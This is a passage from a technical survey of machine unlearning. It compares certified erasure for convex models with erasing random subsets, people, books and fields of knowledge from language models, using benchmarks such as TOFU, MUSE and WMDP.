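An owner with a strongly convex model can still certify the erasure of a large class. Let κ be the smallest curvature of the loss on the retained data. The distance from any parameters w to the retrained model is then at most

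‖∇L(w; D_r)‖ / κ

The owner can fix the noise and the permitted error in advance, then take Newton steps, checking this gradient after each one, until the error is within the limit. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* uses the same check, with gradient descent as a fallback. The check does not depend on which points were removed. For a large class, though, the owner can no longer be sure that one or two steps will be enough, and loses some or all of the saving over retraining.

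### Beyond convex models

The gradient check fails for an ordinary neural network because the gradient can also be small at a saddle point or near a different minimum, perhaps far from the parameters of a retrained model. The flat directions that make the Hessian hard to invert also leave no useful lower limit κ. CureNewton makes the update more stable, but its bound on the loss does not limit how far the result can be from a retrained model.

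Newton certificates have a further weakness even for convex models, because they usually assume that the original training reached the exact minimum. Benarroch and colleagues tested this on a linear model that predicts depth from features of indoor photographs. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton method of Guo and colleagues had an ε of about 4,000, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee, and it became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. Benarroch and colleagues' own method, which follows the actual course of training, gave an ε between about 1 and 10 at every training length they tried.

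In the same experiment, Benarroch and colleagues used a common way around the lack of convexity, training only a final linear layer (1,537 parameters) on features from a frozen network, DINOv2. Fitting the noise to each point reduced it by a median factor of 11 compared with using one level that covers every point. An update took 80 steps, compared with 800 for the original training. The certificate covers the data used to train the final layer, but not the data used to train DINOv2.

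Some certified methods cover whole networks. As Benarroch and colleagues describe them, Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune with noisy gradient steps, while Mu and Klabjan return to an earlier saved model and continue training on the retained data. Both set the noise for the worst case, so they cannot take advantage of points that are easy to erase. Benarroch and colleagues have not extended their own certificate to deep networks because they cannot yet control how one point's influence spreads through non-linear training.

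Sharded retraining is the most general option because it works with any model and any erased set. Private aggregation extends its guarantee to adaptive requests. The guarantee also holds when the erased class is spread over every shard, but every shard must then be retrained, so the method no longer reduces computation.

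## What do a random subset and a class correspond to in a language model?

A classifier has a separate output for each class. A language model has no output for "Harry Potter" or "biosecurity". It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss

ℓ(w; x) = −Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

summed over the positions t in a text x. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, contrast the tens of classes in an image model with the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next at each position. Taken literally, class erasure would remove every position where the correct token is, say, "Paris", which nobody is likely to request. The AG-News test with Llama-2 avoided this problem because its articles had topic labels.

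Random-subset erasure carries over to language models more easily than class erasure, since one can draw documents at random as easily as images. But a document is an awkward unit for removal, because a fact that people want removed may appear in a hundred documents, each of which may contain many other facts. Marino and colleagues point out that in generative models the target is often a fact or concept with no explicit representation in either the model or the data.

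### Passages, people and topics

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, give the closest formal match to the two kinds of erasure. For a whole domain q, such as Harry Potter, the erased set is

D_e = {x ∈ D : φ(x) = q}

where φ assigns each text to a domain. This has the same form as class erasure, with φ in place of the label. The difference is that the labels of CIFAR-10 come with the data, whereas someone has to invent φ and decide whether a newspaper's review of a Harry Potter film belongs to the domain. At the instance level, the erased set contains only the texts that match a given statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old."

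A model could lose that sentence and still answer a rephrased question about Ron's age. Xu and colleagues therefore define an ideal erased set that also includes texts with the same meaning that are not in the training data. As written, the definition doesn't cover paraphrases elsewhere in the training data, which matter more for retraining. If another page mentions Ron's sixteenth birthday, that page stays in the retained set, and a retrained model can learn his age from it.

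One person's records resemble a random subset in some ways and a class in others. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) gives the example of Benedetto Varchi, a historian born in Florence. Erasing Varchi should remove the link between him and Florence but leave everything else about the city. The model also keeps its general ability to answer biographical questions, much as a classifier still recognises ships after forgetting a few images of them. However, it should no longer answer questions about Varchi, and in that respect his records resemble a small class.

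| Request | Nearest case for a classifier | What a retrained model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated passages | random subset | state any fact that also appears in another document |
| One person's records | random subset, grouped by owner | answer similar questions about other people |
| All of one writer's books | part of a class | repeat what reviews and fan sites say about them |
| A field of knowledge | whole class | work out some answers from neighbouring fields |

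### TOFU: erasing invented people

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from these 4,000 pairs. *TOFU* then trained Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all the pairs and tried four methods of erasing 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

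The evaluation uses two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Forget quality compares how strongly the unlearned model and a retrained one favor true answers over false ones on the erased questions. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so a high value means that the test found no significant difference between the two models.

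Erasing two authors left utility largely intact, but forget quality on Llama-2 never exceeded 0.01, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Utility dropped sharply when 10 or 20 authors were erased. Some of those models reached high forget quality, but they were too damaged to use.

These results do not isolate the effect of the erased set's size. Each method made five passes over the erased set in mini-batches of 32, so it updated the model about 6 times to erase 40 pairs and about 62 times to erase 400. The test also becomes stricter as the number of questions grows. The two distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points with 40 questions, but only about 10 with 400, before the p-value falls below 0.05.

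Later studies have kept these three sizes. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), the utility of NPO combined with training on retained data fell from 64.1 at 1% (2 authors) to 56.6 at 5% (10 authors) and was still 56.6 at 10% (20 authors), while its score for forgetting stayed between 71 and 73. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead reports that difficulty rises steadily with size, up to 10%. That study also uses the p-value, so the stricter test may account for part of the rise.

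### WMDP: erasing a field of knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity. The erased set was a limited sample of relevant papers and code documents, from which they aimed to remove knowledge of the whole field. Their method, CUT, pushes the network's internal activations on hazardous texts towards those of a novice and holds its activations on other texts in place. They measured success with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%.

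On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on biosecurity from 65.5% to 29.3% and on cybersecurity from 42.9% to 24.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Two methods from image classification did worse. SCRUB lowered biosecurity accuracy only to 45.2%, and SSD lowered it only to 55.2% while cutting MMLU accuracy to 41.5%.

The average MMLU score does not show damage to knowledge close to the erased topic. CUT preserved college biology and computer science but removed much of the introductory virology and computer security that the model should have kept. A classifier can also confuse an erased class with similar classes, but its labels at least define which images belong to the erased class.

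*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the erased set, which WMDP did not. It used RMU, which maps the erased texts to random internal features, and compared the full erased set with random samples from it. Unlearning with the full set lowered biosecurity accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5%, and unlearning with a random 5% lowered it to 28.0%. MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with the full set and 56.7% with the 5% sample.

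The small samples needed more passes, and with 1% of the texts, RMU took over 70 to match a single pass through all of them. Seventy passes through 1% process slightly fewer texts than one pass through everything, so the number of updates seems to matter more here than the number of different texts. Pal and colleagues suspect that the texts are redundant because they are correlated, and expect the effect to shrink if the examples were independent. In some tests, later training on unrelated data brought the erased knowledge back faster after unlearning with a small sample than after unlearning with the full set.

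*RapidUn* (2025) found a similar pattern when using 10 to 80 examples to remove one implanted behaviour from Llama-3-8B. Every method improved as the number of examples grew. In both experiments, extra examples describe the same target more fully, whereas each extra author in TOFU adds a new target. The number of texts is therefore a poor measure of how much a language model must forget.

### MUSE: news articles and Harry Potter

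*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing both kinds of erasure side by side. Its News task randomly divides BBC articles into erased, retained and unseen sets. Its Books task erases the Harry Potter novels and retains articles from a fan wiki about them, so it removes a body of text but leaves much of the topic.

The table gives their scores for word overlap between the model's output and the correct text, where 100 is a perfect match. "Verbatim" measures how well the model continues erased passages, and "facts" measures how well it answers questions about them. "Retained" measures how well it answers questions about the retained texts. KL is a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones.

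| Method | News: verbatim | Facts | Retained | Books: verbatim | Facts | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
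| NPO with KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

The retrained model's scores differ from those in image classification. After a random erasure from CIFAR-10, retraining often leaves accuracy on the erased images almost unchanged. On News, retraining roughly halves the score for facts, because an article about a politician's new job may contain details found in no other article. Leaving the original model unchanged would therefore be clearly wrong even for a random subset. On the novels, the retrained model still scores well above zero, since it can guess some words and learn some of the plot from the wiki.

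Erasing the novels also did more damage. With NPO and KL, the score on retained text was 17% lower than the retrained model's for News and 40% lower for Books. With gradient ascent and KL, it was 19% and 50% lower. This fits the pattern in classifiers, where erasing a class is more likely to damage the rest of the model. But the two tasks used different base models, and the fan wiki is unusually similar to the text being erased, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the damage comes from coherence alone.

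Lee and colleagues then enlarged the erased news set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and utility fell as the set grew. In a separate test, they split the 3.3 million tokens into four requests and handled them one after another. Utility again tended to fall with each request.

### All at once or in rounds?

Jang and colleagues reached a more favourable result for sequences in 2022. They erased 200-token passages from GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The passages came from a set of 15,000 that are relatively easy to extract, drawn from 16 kinds of text. They used gradient ascent on the erased passages alone, with no retained text to protect the model. They stopped when the model reproduced the passages no better, on average, than text it had never trained on.

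Erasing up to 32 passages at once did little harm to average performance on nine benchmarks, but erasing 128 reduced it substantially at every model size. When Jang and colleagues instead erased the same 128 passages in four successive chunks of 32, average performance hardly changed. Earlier chunks stayed forgotten, and the model forgot later ones faster.

The two procedures also used different mini-batch sizes, because the size always equalled the number of passages being erased. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the result, since smaller mini-batches did more harm when the erased set stayed the same. Stopping separately for each chunk may have helped, because the method could move on as soon as a chunk was forgotten.

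The nine benchmarks also don't measure all of the damage. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model unlearned 32 passages at once, its average benchmark score barely changed, from 49.8% to 49.7%, but its score on dialogue tasks fell from 11.5 to 8.5. The sequential comparison reports only the benchmark scores.

*Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) applied the same method to a longer sequence of 320 passages, split into ten rounds. On OPT, another model with 2.7 billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy dropped by more than 18% and the dialogue score by 13%.

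How well a model survives repeated requests depends heavily on what protects it. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated MUSE's four news requests but used a larger set of pre-training text to keep the model stable. Both the new method and NPO then preserved utility well, so MUSE's decline is not inevitable. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran the four requests with SimNPO, a relative of NPO, with and without a term that separates erased from retained text inside the network:

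| Method | Retained knowledge: after request 1 | After request 4 | Forgetting: after request 1 | After request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.298 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| SimNPO with the added term | 0.423 | 0.410 | 0.839 | 0.604 |
| The same, with a weaker term | 0.473 | 0.061 | – | – |

The added term kept the model useful, but the model forgot less effectively with each request. With a weaker term, the model collapsed by the third request, so a setting that seems safe after one batch can still fail by the third.

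Contrary to Jang and colleagues, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls sequential unlearning the harder task, because small errors can accumulate. When its method erased 400 TOFU pairs in five rounds of 80, results on the erased pairs stayed close to those from retraining throughout. *FIT to Forget* (2026) also warns that repeating an unlearning method often degrades a model rapidly.

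The case for sequences has some practical support. According to Bushipaka and colleagues, the winner of a 2025 competition on erasing sensitive content worked through the erased set sequentially, pairing each erased example with several retained ones. They also describe batch unlearning as unstable, but cite earlier research for this. The winning system changed both the order and the amount of retained data, so its success doesn't show that the order helped.

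The 2022 finding therefore holds for gradient ascent without protection on a small number of passages, but it does not justify a general rule that rounds are safer. An owner may also use both approaches. *ICCU* (2026) treats updating after every request as impractical and collects requests into periodic rounds that may each cover several topics.

### Drawing the boundary

The owner of a classifier can list every image of a class, but a list of the text on a topic is always uncertain. It can omit text the model memorised or include text the model never saw. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested both errors. Unlearning requests that were too narrow left memorised text behind. Requests that included unseen text removed nothing extra and damaged the rest of the model, and the unseen text caused most of the harm. A collection of biosecurity papers could easily contain both memorised and unseen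 text.

Related facts make a narrow request harder to satisfy. *UIPE* (2025) found that erasing related knowledge along with the target improved forgetting of the target, but it describes building a complete set of related knowledge as infeasible. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) measured whether facts that remain in the model still support an erased one. As the erased set grew from 50 to 100 facts, the supporting facts became less reliable, but so did the rest of the model.

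Similar texts in the retained set cause the same trouble as similar images. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) compared two versions of a TOFU task on Llama-2 and found unlearning harder when the retained set contained paraphrases of the erased text. Unlearning also mainly damages knowledge similar to what was erased. In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), the score on retained invented authors fell from 89.9% after the first pass of unlearning to 66.1% after the fifth, while the score on real authors fell from 71.2% to 58.4% and the score on general facts fell only from 81.9% to 79.9%.

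This suggests protecting the neighbours during unlearning, but the evidence on how to do so conflicts. Li, Pan and colleagues got better results by retaining unrelated Wikipedia text, because hazardous knowledge tended to return when the retained text covered the same subjects. *ASRU* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, found that examples similar to the erased ones were essential. Replacing all of them with noise lowered the score on retained data from 0.54 to 0.30. The best choice of retained data may depend on whether the neighbours contain the knowledge to be erased.

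The choice of what to erase matters even when the amount is fixed. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) selected sets that were easier and harder to unlearn than TOFU's standard one, and their difficulty ranking was the same for every method tested. Jang and colleagues had earlier found large differences between kinds of text. Erasing eight passages of email lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark performance by 0.4 points, while erasing eight passages from patent documents lowered it by 4.5.

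### A reference that few can afford

Language models differ most seriously from classifiers in how hard it is to produce the retrained model for comparison. Retraining a ResNet on CIFAR-10 takes minutes, but a language model's knowledge usually comes from pre-training on a huge collection of text. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the overview of the competition, calls comparison with a retrained model infeasible because it would mean repeating the pre-training. Xu and colleagues add that the full collection is usually unavailable.

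TOFU and MUSE work around this by adding the texts in a short final stage of training. Their retrained models start from the same pre-trained network and repeat only that stage, without the erased texts. This gives a fair reference as long as the pre-training data contained nothing about those texts. MUSE uses Llama-2 for its News dataset because the model was released before the BBC articles were published, and TOFU uses fictional authors. Neither solution helps someone whose records were in the original pre-training data.

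WMDP has no retrained model to compare against and aims for the accuracy of random guessing. This target may be too strict for removing particular documents, since a model retrained without the listed papers could still answer some questions from textbooks. It is reasonable for making a model less dangerous, which is WMDP's purpose.

Retraining limits what researchers test, even when they repeat only the short final stage. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports Phi-1.5 results only for TOFU's 10% erasure, partly because nobody had published retrained versions of that model for 1% and 5%. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) ran six methods at all three erasure sizes but ran its adversarial and multilingual tests only at the smallest, which covers two authors. Sequences of erasures require more retraining, because the ideal comparison in *FIT to Forget* needs a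 separate retrained model after every round.
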